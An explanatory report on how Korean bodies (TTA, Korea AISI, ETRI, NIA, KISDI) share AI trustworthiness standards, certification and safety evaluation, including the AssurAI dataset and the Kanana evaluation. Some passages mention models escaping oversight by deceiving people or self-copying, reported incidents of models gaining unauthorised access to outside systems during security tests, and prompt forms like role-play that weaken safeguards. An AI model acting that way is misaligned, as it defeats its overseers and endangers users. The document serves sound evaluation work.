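# How Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association shares AI trustworthiness work with the AI Safety Institute, ETRI, NIA and KISDI

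## The five bodies, their legal footing and the ministry that connects them

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) is South Korea's standards, testing and certification body for information and communications technology (ICT). Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) centres on trustworthiness, meaning the qualities that let people rely on an AI system. "Trustworthiness" is the usual English translation of the Korean policy term 신뢰성 (*sinroeseong*). TTA writes technical requirements for trustworthy AI with the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) and certifies systems that meet its criteria.

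Four other bodies also work on AI trustworthiness. The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) evaluates and researches the risks of advanced AI. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large laboratory, hosts Korea AISI and drafts international standards. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) runs data programmes and supports digital government, and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) researches policy, including AI ethics. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) commissions work from all of them, which explains much of the overlap in what they do.

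### What kind of organisation each one is

TTA is an association with its own legal personality. Its legal basis is the Framework Act on Broadcasting Communications Development, under which MSIT authorises a body to make and spread ICT standards. Its funding comes from membership fees, testing and certification charges, and government projects. It is neither a ministry office nor a regulator, so a company breaks no law by ignoring a TTA standard.

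ETRI and KISDI are both government-funded research institutes, but they fall under different statutes. ETRI comes under the statute for science and technology institutes and answers to the research council for that field. KISDI comes under the parallel statute for economics and the humanities, whose research council sits under the Prime Minister. Both institutes receive a state contribution and take on commissioned studies. NIA is a public agency provided for by the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. MSIT supervises it, and it carries out programmes that the government has decided on.

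Korea AISI has no separate legal personality. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* described the plan in October 2024 for an institute inside ETRI, with offices in Pangyo and three research divisions covering safety policy, evaluation and technology. Ten ETRI employees and some secondees were to run it at first, with about twenty more people to follow after 2025. Its researchers sign as ETRI staff. For example, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, a Korean guide by 최, 송 and colleagues to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, lists their affiliation as ETRI's AI Safety Institute and gives ETRI e-mail addresses. Korea AISI is therefore part of ETRI, though it has a statutory task of its own.

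The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) enforces Korea's AI law. The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing a government inspection and violating a corrective order among the breaches for which a company can be fined. MSIT has promised a one-year grace period before it imposes administrative fines. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, so the first fines should not be imposed before early 2027.

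### Self-check, standard, test, verification, certification

Korean policy papers distinguish between these words with some care, but translations often lose the distinctions. To see how the words differ, suppose a small firm in Seoul sells a program that ranks job applicants.

In a self-check, a firm's own staff answer a list of questions about their practice, such as whether they recorded where the training data came from and whether they can explain a result to a user. MSIT and KISDI publish such a list, which the report calls the self-checklist. No law requires a firm to fill it in, and no outsider has to see the answers.

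A standard is a published text that many parties have agreed on. It might define what a stable ranking is and how to measure one, but it contains no assessment of any firm's program. TTA adopts Korean ICT standards, and ETRI staff draft international ones. Firms can choose whether to follow them, unless a law or contract makes a standard binding.

Testing a program means running it. A tester might submit each CV twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and count how often the rank changes. The result is a measurement, and someone still has to decide whether it is good enough. "Evaluation" means much the same thing and is the more common word for testing general AI models. TTA tests products, while Korea AISI evaluates advanced models. Neither has a general power to require that a system be submitted for testing.

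In verification, someone compares the test results and the firm's documents with a list of requirements and decides, item by item, whether the firm has met them. The firm can do this itself or bring in a third party such as TTA. The requirements can vary by product. In its 2021 plan for verification, the government gave five sample safety items and would have applied all five to a self-driving car but only one, the exclusion of abnormal data from learning, to a chatbot.

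In certification, an outside body confirms that the program has passed and issues a certificate that the firm can show to customers. TTA does this through its voluntary Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT) scheme.

### How the 2021 strategy shared out the work

Most of this vocabulary, and much of the present division of labour, goes back to the South Korean government's *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)*, a strategy for trustworthy AI dated 13 May 2021. In it, the government concluded that companies, especially small ones, lacked the means to put into practice the AI ethics standards it had published in December 2020. The strategy also responded to the recent embarrassment of Iruda, a Korean start-up's chatbot that had gone offline about a month after its launch amid complaints about hate speech and the handling of personal data.

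The government defined trustworthiness as a set of value criteria that includes safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness. It then planned three measures for companies. First, a development guidebook would turn principles into technical and ethical requirements. A verification scheme would then assess how far a developer had followed the guidebook, and products that passed could be certified.

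A chart at the end of the strategy matches tasks to organisations under MSIT:

| Organisation | Task in the 2021 chart |
|---|---|
| KISDI | Putting AI ethics into practice; checklists for different groups; ethics education |
| NIA | Defining categories of high-risk AI; support for revising individual laws |
| TTA, with an industry association | Framework for building trustworthy AI; voluntary private certification |
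| Software Policy & Research Institute | Surveys of policy and of the AI industry |
| Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation | Research and development on trustworthiness |

The chart assigns questions of conduct to KISDI, engineering to TTA and legal categories to NIA, but ETRI is not on it. Korea AISI did not yet exist, so nobody had a task named "safety evaluation"; safety was treated as one property of trustworthiness. The strategy also has a long passage on the quality of training data, with indicators such as label accuracy and the statistical diversity of raw data, but the chart assigns that work to no one. The roles of KISDI and TTA overlapped from the start. The guidebook was to cover ethics and personal data protection as well as technical properties, and one idea for spreading the ethics checklists was to build them into the certification criteria.

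The government chose private certification first because the market was young, products differed widely, and large firms such as Kakao and Naver were already writing their own codes. A council of manufacturers and service providers was to set the detailed criteria, such as requiring products to be developed in line with the guidebook and to pass verification. Certification would start with smart speakers and chatbots. To encourage companies to seek it, the government planned to consider having public bodies give preference to certified products when purchasing.

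CAT grew out of this assignment. TTA opened the scheme in late 2023 and has since moved to version 2.0. It remains voluntary and covers trustworthiness in the broad sense used in 2021, with safety as one component. The strategy also raised the possibility of a second certificate, issued by the government, for fields such as medicine and transport, where a failure could injure people. Korea's later general AI law contained no article providing for one.

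### What the AI Basic Act adds

That law is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, or AI Basic Act. Five of its articles, as the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists them after the amendment of January 2026, bear directly on the work of the five bodies.

Article 12 allows MSIT to operate an AI Safety Institute, which gives Korea AISI a statutory basis that it lacked when it opened. The institute's tasks are those of a research body: analysing risks, studying policy, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with institutes abroad. The American think tank ITIF considers this mandate too limited. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (ITIF, 2025) proposes amending Article 12 so that the institute may evaluate AI systems after deployment, monitor failures and publish what it finds, which suggests that the current mandate does not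 cover these tasks.

Articles 14 and 15, on standardisation and training data, are promotional provisions that give the government grounds to fund and organise such work, as the US International Trade Administration notes in its summary of the law. They do not reserve standards for TTA or data for NIA. Article 39 allows the ministry to entrust tasks to other organisations, so who does what depends more on decrees and ministerial decisions than on the Act.

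Article 30, which covers support for verifying and certifying AI safety and trustworthiness, matters most for TTA. MSIT may help private organisations that verify and certify AI on their own initiative, for instance by distributing development guidelines or paying for equipment. Providers of high-impact AI should try to obtain verification or certification beforehand, and public bodies that want to use such AI must give priority consideration to products that have it. This gives a scheme like CAT an advantage in public purchasing without making it compulsory. The Act does not name CAT, and Article 30 does not give TTA a monopoly.

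The firm in the invented hiring example can meet its legal duties without applying for a certificate. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated in 2025 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines "high-impact AI" as systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, which include assessments for employment and loans. Article 34 therefore requires the firm to manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep a human in charge and document all this. Under Article 27 of the enforcement decree, the firm must also post the main points at its premises or on its website, with the name and contact details of the responsible person, and keep its records for five years.

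Article 27 of the Act, as distinct from Article 27 of the decree, concerns ethics principles. On that basis, the South Korean government issued *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) on 21 August 2026, which sets out three values and seven principles for the whole of society. They have no legal force, but ethics standards in particular fields are to build on them, and a new self-check list is to follow.

In 2021, 신뢰성 was the umbrella term and included safety. The 2026 principles treat the two separately, and the official English for 신뢰성 is now "Reliability", which means that an AI system should hold a minimum level of performance, stay within its intended purpose and permissions, and work steadily under varied conditions. Fairness and transparency have their own principles. TTA's certificate still uses 신뢰성 in the wide sense, so the term means different things in the ethics principles and the certification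 scheme. That seems likely to cause trouble for anyone who tries to map one document onto the other.

The law is still changing. Part of the January amendment was not due to take effect until 21 July 2026, along with a revised decree. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a draft of that decree in which MSIT proposed a procedure for confirming which AI products public buyers should consider first. This procedure would affect the same incentive as certification. The journalist 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine further amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, all then pending. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety, a field close to Korea AISI's.

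### Who wrote the official guidelines

The Act states its duties briefly, and companies learn what they involve from five guidelines. MSIT released drafts of these on 17 September 2025, nine days after the draft decree, according to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025). NIA hosted the drafts on its website. The final versions came out after the Act took effect. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) lists all five as publications of the ministry, but it is harder to establish who wrote them.

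| Guideline | Article of the Act | Body credited |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 31 | MSIT |
| Safety | 32 | MSIT |
| Determining whether AI is high-impact | 33 | NIA |
| Duties of high-impact AI operators | 34 | MSIT, with TTA's guidebook as a main reference |
| Impact assessment | 35 | MSIT |

The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on operator duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, credits NIA only in passing. An answer to a common question refers companies to the guideline on determining high-impact AI and puts NIA's name in brackets after the title. This fits the 2021 chart, in which NIA had the task of defining high-risk categories. If KISDI or Korea AISI drafted any of the other guidelines, the covers don't show it, because they carry the ministry's name.

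TTA's influence on the operator-duty guideline is much better documented. MSIT used three main references: the TTA guidebook for developing trustworthy AI, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the European Union's AI Act. The ministry said it chose the TTA guidebook because it is concrete, suits Korean industry, and builds on the government's own ethics standards. It then matched the guidebook's requirements to the duties in Article 34. For example, risk analysis and internal governance correspond to the duty to manage risk, and traceability corresponds to the duty to keep documents. The OECD's *Guidelines for Development of Trustworthy AI* counts fifteen requirements in the guidebook, and ten of them appear in this matching.

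The guidebook has not become law. MSIT states in the guideline that it has no binding force, and the minister may only recommend even the more formal ministerial notice under Article 34. Yet a company that wants to know what "risk management" means in practice will find TTA's requirements offered as the Korean answer. MSIT also recommends in the guideline that operators above a certain size show objectivity through an independent internal unit or through verification or certification by an outside body, which favours certifiers. TTA is an obvious candidate to be that outside body, although the guideline leaves the choice open.

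The provision on impact assessment is similarly soft. Under Article 35, reproduced in the *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), providers of high-impact AI should endeavour to assess its effects on fundamental rights in advance. Public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have undergone the assessment. A firm selling its hiring program to a city government could therefore present an impact assessment, a certificate or both, and the Act does not rank the two.

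### The AI Safety Consortium

The AI Safety Consortium is the only documented arrangement that brings all five bodies together. Twenty-four organisations from industry, universities and research institutes signed a memorandum to form it around Korea AISI when the institute opened in November 2024. The signatories included TTA's Center for Trustworthy AI and departments of NIA and KISDI. ETRI takes part through AISI, which it hosts.

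The commitment is loose. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* describes the consortium's purpose as practical research through small, project-based collaboration. Members' findings are to inform Korean and international discussion of safety norms. The institute proposes that the consortium report information to the government and advise it on technology and policy, and that the government give policy direction in return. The consortium would also exchange findings with the international network of AI safety institutes and help make safety evaluations compatible across countries.

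If that last aim succeeded, it would directly affect TTA, since a certifier needs tests whose results hold elsewhere. But the signatories kept their own schemes and commissions from MSIT. In its account of the consortium, the institute names no completed project, assigns no subjects to particular members, and gives no procedure for cases where Korea AISI and TTA examine the same system and reach different results.

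## Ethics checks and technical requirements: KISDI and TTA

KISDI and TTA both start from the national AI ethics standards, which the government adopted in December 2020. KISDI and MSIT turned the standards into questions about how an organisation behaves, while TTA turned them into requirements for the people who build a system.

### The ethics standards of 2020

The standards consist of three basic principles and ten core requirements, which the newspaper Asia Economy listed from the draft in November 2020. The principles are human dignity, the public good of society and the "purposiveness of technology", which roughly means that AI should remain a tool for human ends. The requirements are human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, avoidance of harm, publicness, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. MSIT scheduled a public hearing for 7 December and asked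 citizens to email comments to KISDI, so the institute was involved in this work before the 2021 strategy assigned it the subject.

Some of the ten are much easier to check than others. An engineer can partly check diversity by counting the women in a training set, but nobody has a comparable count for solidarity. The South Korean government still treated engineering work as part of ethics in its 2021 strategy, which described trustworthiness as a set of core values for practising AI ethics and helping users accept AI. By that description, TTA's technical work is one way of carrying out the ethics standards.

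### Questions for an organisation, items for a developer

The government planned separate self-checklists for different groups, which makes sense because a developer and a company that buys a chatbot control different things.

The guidebook also consists of questions. TTA divided its 15 requirements into 67 verification items, nearly all of which begin "Have you" or "Do you" in English. The English wording appears in a crosswalk, a table that matches up two documents. TTA wrote the crosswalk in consultation with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published it (NIST, 2024). The guidebook is for practitioners who develop AI products and services, and its order roughly follows the steps of building a system.

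| Stage of work | Requirements | Items | Examples of what TTA asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1–3 | 11 | Risk factors, a governance group, the test environment |
| Data | 4–6 | 19 | Origin of data, outliers, bias in collection and labelling |
| Model | 7–10 | 12 | Open-source libraries, attacks on the model, explanation of results |
| Implementation | 11–13 | 14 | A safe mode, alerts to operators, explanations users can follow |
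| Operation | 14–15 | 11 | Logs, changes to data, the limits of the service |

Answering the guidebook's questions takes more technical knowledge than completing a self-check. They include whether the team has a defence against model extraction, an attack in which someone copies a model by studying its answers to many queries, and whether the team removed too many features from the data during pre-processing. A personnel manager would need help to answer either question.

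The 67 items cover the ten ethics requirements unevenly. Fourteen concern bias, which falls under diversity, and another fourteen concern explanation and disclosure, which fall under transparency. Data management, safety and accountability are also well represented. Solidarity and publicness have no item, and no item mentions personal data by name. This is probably because a second person must be able to check the answer to a verification item against a document or a test. Not all of TTA's items meet this standard. For example, TTA asks whether the developer has "made an effort" to recruit diverse data labellers, and a developer could answer yes even if its labellers all had similar backgrounds.

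### Transparency, from principle to evidence

Transparency was a requirement in 2020 and is still one of the ethics principles of August 2026, which word it more fully. The invented Seoul firm whose program ranks job applicants again serves as an example.

In the 2026 text, the South Korean government recommends that suppliers tell both users and affected people that AI is in use. When a decision seriously affects someone's rights or opportunities, the supplier should help that person understand the criteria and main grounds for it. The supplier should also have a procedure for people who want an explanation or need information to object. The government accepts that trade secrets, security and personal data may limit what a supplier reveals, and where principles conflict, it leaves the parties concerned to balance them.

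To give an invented example, a self-check question on this might read, "Do we tell applicants that a program ranks them, and can we explain a ranking to someone who asks?" A manager can answer it in an afternoon and may discover that nobody told the applicants. But a yes-or-no question leaves out the balancing of competing interests, so it doesn't help the manager decide how much explanation is enough when the ranking method is a trade secret. A firm can also tick "yes" without checking properly.

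TTA's guidebook covers the same subject in requirements 10, 13 and 15. The developer has to consider whether explainable AI, a family of techniques for showing what drove a result, would work for the model, and find another measure if it would not. A specification should describe how the team developed the model and how it operates. TTA also asks for criteria for judging explanations, plain words in place of technical terms, and user surveys. The hiring firm would therefore end up with a technical review, a specification, a set of criteria and some survey results. These would be more useful than a ticked box because an outsider could read them and disagree with the firm's own verdict.

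However, these items may not cover the applicant. TTA words them in terms of "users", and the user of a hiring program is normally the employer. The government in 2026 defines affected people separately from users because a system can harm someone who never uses it. A firm could give recruiters excellent explanations and satisfy all fourteen items, read literally, while leaving a rejected applicant with no way to ask why.

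### From guidebook to standard

On 6 December 2023 the South Korean government and TTA turned this material into an association standard, "Requirements to enhancing trustworthiness for AI systems". An association standard comes from a standards organisation and is separate from national and international standards. This one was Korea's first on AI trustworthiness. It builds on the 2020 ethics standards and on six guidebooks for different fields, three from 2022 and three from 2023.

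The standard has the same fifteen requirements as the general guidebook, but moves traceability from fourteenth to fourth. All fifteen are mandatory, but only for firms that choose to follow the standard. MSIT and TTA chose this strict form because they had in mind the "high-risk" systems in a bill then before the National Assembly.

The standard mainly adds a common vocabulary. It defines eight life-cycle stages, from inception to disposal, and six kinds of stakeholder, including the people an AI system affects, a category that covers the job applicant. It also divides trustworthiness into twelve characteristics, such as robustness, fairness and privacy. One of the twelve is reliability, which in Korean is 신뢰성, the same word used for trustworthiness as a whole. MSIT and TTA kept the terms consistent with three documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and left out general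 software requirements and network operation. They next planned to standardise the verification process and extend the standard to particular sectors.

### What the comparison with NIST reveals

NIST's risk management framework has 72 subcategories, and in the crosswalk TTA matched 53 of them to items in the guidebook. Of the guidebook's 67 items, 63 have a counterpart in the NIST framework. The other four are narrow points about data and bias: plotting the distribution of the training data, recording with varied devices, checking whether too many features have been removed, and looking for bias in the user interface. The guidebook is therefore more detailed than the framework on some aspects of data engineering.

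The nineteen American subcategories without a Korean counterpart are broader. Several concern decisions that managers make before the engineers start or after they finish, such as how much risk the organisation will tolerate, what business value the system has, how to retire it safely, and whether development or deployment should go ahead. A developer can work through all 67 Korean items without justifying the decision to build the system. The Korean items also omit environmental impact and the monitoring of pre-trained models. The lack of monitoring matters for small firms, which often build on a model that another company trained. Many of the nineteen data items concern training data that such a firm may never have seen.

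The figure of 53 also somewhat overstates the guidebook's coverage, because some matches are very loose. NIST wants developers to evaluate a system regularly for safety risks and to demonstrate that it is safe and can fail safely. The only guidebook item matched to this is whether the developer has obtained a simulator, if the system needs a virtual test environment. For privacy risk, TTA offers two items on "protected attributes", which usually means traits such as sex or race on which a system might discriminate, so those items are really about fairness. The crosswalk therefore doesn't show that a firm following the guidebook has largely met the American framework.

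### Does a firm need both?

Both documents are voluntary. The guidebook is probably more useful for the hiring firm because it is linked to the AI Basic Act's duties for high-impact AI. Working through it will also give the firm evidence for many self-check questions on bias, transparency and accountability. A completed self-check doesn't provide the same evidence for the guidebook, because it contains no test plan or model specification. The self-checklist is still worth an hour of the firm's time because it covers the ethics requirements that TTA left out and includes the question of whether the product is a good idea.

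Most of TTA's questions about training data and model attacks would be useless to an agency whose staff only use AI in office work. Such an agency needs questions about who checks the output and who answers for it. In October, 이 (2026) reported in *공공기관에서 AI가 만든 결과물 검증 책임은 사람에게* that the Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology, a public agency, has written internal rules on checking AI output, managing data and assigning responsibility.

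The obvious objection to self-checks is that nobody outside the organisation verifies them. The organisation has reason to judge itself generously, and people harmed by its system get nothing from the result. According to 김 (2026), in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개…업계 "권리 보호·기업 지침 보강해야"*, civil society groups raised a related point about the 2026 principles when they asked for protection of basic rights and procedures for redress, while industry wanted concrete guides and support.

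The best defence of self-checks is that many organisations would otherwise have no check at all. A school or a small agency has no engineers to produce test records, so an assessor would find little to assess. This seems to justify self-checks as a way of noticing problems, but it doesn't make the answers good evidence for a customer or a regulator. A developer can also fill in the guidebook alone, though that leaves records someone else could examine later. The agency above evidently wanted more than its own assessment, since it also obtained a confirmation mark as an institution that complies with AI ethics.

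MSIT has at times treated the two subjects as one. Cha's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* reported that in August 2022 the ministry held an AI ethics policy forum with KISDI and TTA, where companies discussed the lessons of the Iruda chatbot. *인공지능 윤리(AI Ethics)* (유, 윤 and 최, 2024) argued for teaching AI technology and ethics together and for fitting ethics policy to each industry. A joint document for one sector, with both conduct questions and technical items, would follow naturally from that approach.

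### The principles of August 2026

MSIT and KISDI also led the revision of the ethics standards, which began in December 2025, and released a first draft in late May 2026. The news site Digital Today described the draft as carrying forward the 2020 standards and also aiming to clear up confusion among the many guidelines that ministries and agencies had since issued. According to 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*, the drafters had received 116 written comments and made accountability a separate principle by a public forum on 14 August. Accountability had been among the ten requirements of 2020, so the comments led the drafters to restore a requirement that the first draft had demoted. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) puts the final number of opinions at 153.

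In practice, the new principles replace the 2020 standards. MLex's *South Korea unveils final draft of national AI ethics principles* (2026) calls the principles an update of the 2020 text, and sector guidelines are now to build on the new one. However, the 2026 document has no clause repealing the 2020 standards and doesn't mention them. Privacy, accountability, safety and transparency keep their names. Diversity has become fairness and inclusiveness, while human-centredness and reliability are new headings. Publicness, solidarity and data management no longer have their own headings.

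KISDI's self-checklist therefore needs rewriting, since its questions follow requirements that the government has since rearranged. MSIT has promised a self-checklist for companies, versions for particular sectors, an explanatory guide and teaching materials. An annex to the principles already lists 126 roles (41 for suppliers, 36 for users and 49 for government and society), many of which could become self-check questions with almost no rewording. The new checklist's usefulness will depend largely on how specific it is. Experts told Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, that the principles resemble a broad declaration of values and that their effect will depend on practice in each sector. The National Research Foundation has already drawn on the national text for its own seven principles, announced on 7 September, as 박 (2026) reported in *NRF, 연구관리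 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시*.

The guidebook's 2023 edition predates some of the risks that now worry the South Korean government. When the government presented the new principles, it cited incidents between April and July 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. The principles therefore include limits on an AI system's access rights, and they also warn against excessive reliance on AI. None of the guidebook's 67 items deals directly with either subject, though one covers human intervention when a decision is uncertain and its effects are large. The follow-up work that MSIT announced in August did not include a new edition of the guidebook.

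### Has TTA moved into ethics assessment?

In spring 2026, AgentScout's *South Korea's TTA Designated as AI Ethics Assessment Agency* reported that TTA had received authority in April to assess and certify AI systems against international ethical standards. This would bring TTA directly into KISDI's area of work. The article doesn't name the body that granted the authority or the standards in question. It also forecasts savings of 20 to 40 per cent in compliance costs without showing a calculation. The designation may be real, but the article is not enough evidence to treat it as established.

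There is firmer evidence that TTA now assesses how organisations behave. Digital Today reported that on 15 May 2026 TTA announced a CAT certificate for the Gyeonggi provincial government's AI governance system, the first in a new governance category. TTA used ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI. The province had given its governor final responsibility for AI. Who is responsible for what is the sort of thing an ethics self-check covers, but here TTA examined it from outside.

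## Safety evaluation and trustworthiness certification: Korea AISI and TTA

TTA's certificate for Gyeonggi concerned the way a provincial government runs its AI. For language models, Korea AISI does the work closest to TTA's, but its job is different. Its evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping to break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. TTA's assessors work from a stated list of requirements. A model with excellent documentation can still be good at hacking, so a pass from TTA doesn't predict what Korea AISI would find.

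### How Korea AISI began and what it does

Korea AISI opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 27 November 2024. At the opening, its director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and would help Korean companies avoid obstacles abroad. Asia Business Daily reported that it started with eight staff from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. The British institute had about 130 staff at the time.

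The institute's stated purpose still includes helping exporters. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists the competitiveness of Korean AI companies alongside risk evaluation. Its *AI Safety Assessment* describes the core of the technical work and gives two examples of risks that need to be managed at national level. One is a model that could help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could escape human oversight by getting past safety mechanisms, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The institute develops evaluation frameworks for such risks with industry and universities, and builds the test datasets and software.

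The rest of Korea AISI's remit overlaps with other bodies' work. Its *AI Safety Research* includes work on reducing bias and explaining a system's decisions, which TTA's guidebook also covers. Its *AI Safety Policy* includes research on AI ethics, which is KISDI's field, and a consulting service that advises companies on certification, international evaluations and foreign rules. A company could therefore take the institute's advice on getting certified and later have the institute test its model. This dual role is tolerable while Korea AISI has no power over anyone, but it would look worse if buyers began to rely on the institute's results.

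In practice, Korea AISI seems to focus more on dangerous risks. For *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*, 정현정 (2026) visited both the institute and Selectstar, a private company that evaluates AI. Selectstar runs tailored tests on services that firms already use. Korea AISI's staff test new Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the independent behaviour of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

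### The evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5

The main documented case of Korea AISI and TTA working on the same model is the evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, made by Kakao, the company behind Korea's most popular messaging app. MSIT announced the results on 29 December 2025 and called the evaluation the country's first of this kind. *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (MLex, 2025) reports that Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, and Mistral 0.3, from France's Mistral. The ministry wanted to show that Korea could test advanced systems with its own tools and contribute to the ten-member international network of safety institutes.

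Press accounts of the evaluation give a ranking but not the numbers behind it. They credit the ministry, Korea AISI and TTA jointly, but don't identify the datasets or which evaluator ran which tests. AssurAI, a Korean safety dataset that TTA had just helped build, was probably one of the datasets, because its builders had already used it to score Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model. The two evaluators' remits suggest that TTA brought AssurAI and Korea AISI brought tests for more dangerous abilities, but this is a guess because the division of work is undocumented.

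Without scores, the ranking shows only that Kanana did better than two particular models on tests the Korean bodies chose. Both were foreign models from 2024, so the result doesn't place Kanana among the leading models of December 2025. It also doesn't establish that Kanana is safe enough for any given use, since nobody has reported a pass mark. The size of Kanana's lead matters too, as the published results from AssurAI show.

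### What AssurAI measures

Lim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AssurAI*, describe a dataset of 11,480 test items in Korean, of which 9,560 are text and the rest concern images, video and audio. They built it because most safety datasets are in English and miss content that is offensive or harmful in Korea. Specialists in AI, education and psychology chose 35 risks from two existing lists, looking for ones that matter internationally and in Korea and are reasonably easy to write test items for.

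The 35 risks fall into six groups: violent content, harm between people, sexual and other sensitive content, misinformation, illegal activity, and broader social effects such as over-reliance on AI. The number of items per risk varies by design. Discriminatory activities have 1,000 items and privacy violations have 900, because each covers many different situations. None of the risks deals specifically with hacking or with a model escaping human oversight. AssurAI mostly measures whether a model produces harmful content, so it is much closer to TTA's usual concerns than to the risks Korea AISI prioritizes.

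Five research laboratories divided up the risks and wrote a tenth of the dataset's items by hand. Selectstar then had trained crowd workers produce the rest from those samples. Three people independently labelled each item. Experts from the University of Seoul, Keimyung University and elsewhere acted as a red team, deliberately looking for weaknesses in the data and sending back corrections.

Each item takes one of eight forms. Some are plain questions, while others ask the model to play a role, reason step by step or follow a conversation that drifts towards a risky subject. Safety scores can vary widely by form. In a small pilot, Google's video model Veo 2.0 averaged 4.06 out of 5 for safety on plain questions but 1.88 on prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The lower figure comes from only 17 cases, and the judge saw a single frame of each video.

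For text, Lim and colleagues tested four open-weight models and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the answers from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe).

| Model | Developer | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 | LG | 3.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | 3.87 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 3.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 3.30 |

Llama scored significantly lower than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. If MSIT used AssurAI in December, it compared Kanana with models from the developers of the two lowest scorers here. Beating Llama would then be unremarkable, and a lead of a tenth of a point over Mistral could easily be noise. A comparison with EXAONE, another Korean model, would have been more informative.

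Small differences should also be treated with care because the judge is an AI. In slides on the international network's joint tests, Korea AISI reported that a round in ten languages had shown scoring to be subjective, translation imperfect and automatic evaluation limited. Lim and colleagues accept that judgements of harm remain partly subjective and that a fixed dataset becomes outdated as models change.

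### A test that the developer helped to build

The paper's authors include three from TTA and three from Kakao. Kakao ran the dataset on its commercial models, and the team used the results to revise the early stages of construction. If the December evaluation drew on AssurAI, then Kakao, unlike Meta and Mistral, had seen the test questions beforehand and had some influence over them.

This could affect the score even if Kakao did nothing improper. A safety team that sees its model fail on a set of prompts will try to fix those failures, as it should. The model then gets safer on those prompts, but its score on them becomes a poorer guide to its behavior on others. The pilot could also have shaped the items less visibly, if questions were dropped or reworded because Kakao's models handled them in unexpected ways.

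The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Someone has to try a new test on real models, and a Korean test needs a company with Korean products. Academic laboratories designed the items, and people outside Kakao labelled and attacked them. Because the material is now public, any developer can practise on it, which reduces Kakao's advantage but makes the test easier for everyone to prepare for. The December result still has some value, but a fair comparison needs new items that no developer has seen. TTA or Korea AISI would be well placed to write and keep them.

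Kakao has since used AssurAI without either body. On 18 August 2026 the company announced results for two small open models, Kanana-2 1.3B and 3B, which it had released on 28 July. *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* (Kim, 2026) reported an overall score of 0.70 for each. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen scored 0.68 and 0.58 in the comparison with the 1.3B model, and 0.66 and 0.62 in the comparison with the 3B model. Kakao ran the 9,560 text items on its own evaluation platform, regrouped the 35 risks into five categories and had an AI mark the answers.

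Kakao therefore developed the model, helped write the test, ran it and published the results. The model's lead of 0.02 over Gemma is too small to mean much without an error margin, and readers can't tell from the announcement what share of answers a score of 0.70 represents. The evaluation still has some value because the dataset is public, so others can repeat it. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*, Kakao intends to run such checks routinely before releasing its models, and to extend them to agents.

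### KT's certificate

The telecoms company KT took the other route, announcing on 8 July 2026 that its language model Mideum K 2.5 Pro had received CAT 2.0 from TTA. The model has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and KT sells it only to businesses, for work such as customer service and internal automation. Yun (2026) reported in *KT Corporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI 'Mideum K 2.5 Pro'* that KT had already obtained a certificate for an earlier model in the series.

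There is no evidence that Korea AISI also evaluated this model. Yun mentions no such test, and Korea AISI had published no result for it by August, when Kanana was still the only named model with published results. The institute has released a list of the models it tested up to April 2026, but the entries name the tests without giving results, so a buyer who found KT's model there would not learn how it performed.

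Suppose a bank wants the model to answer customers and update their accounts. TTA's certificate shows that an outside assessor checked KT's product against a set of requirements, which should save the bank some work. It does not show whether a determined customer could get the model to reveal someone else's data once it is connected to the bank's systems. A Korea AISI evaluation could cover that sort of failure, but it would show little about whether KT keeps proper records or who at KT is responsible for mistakes. The bank would want both, plus a test of its own installation.

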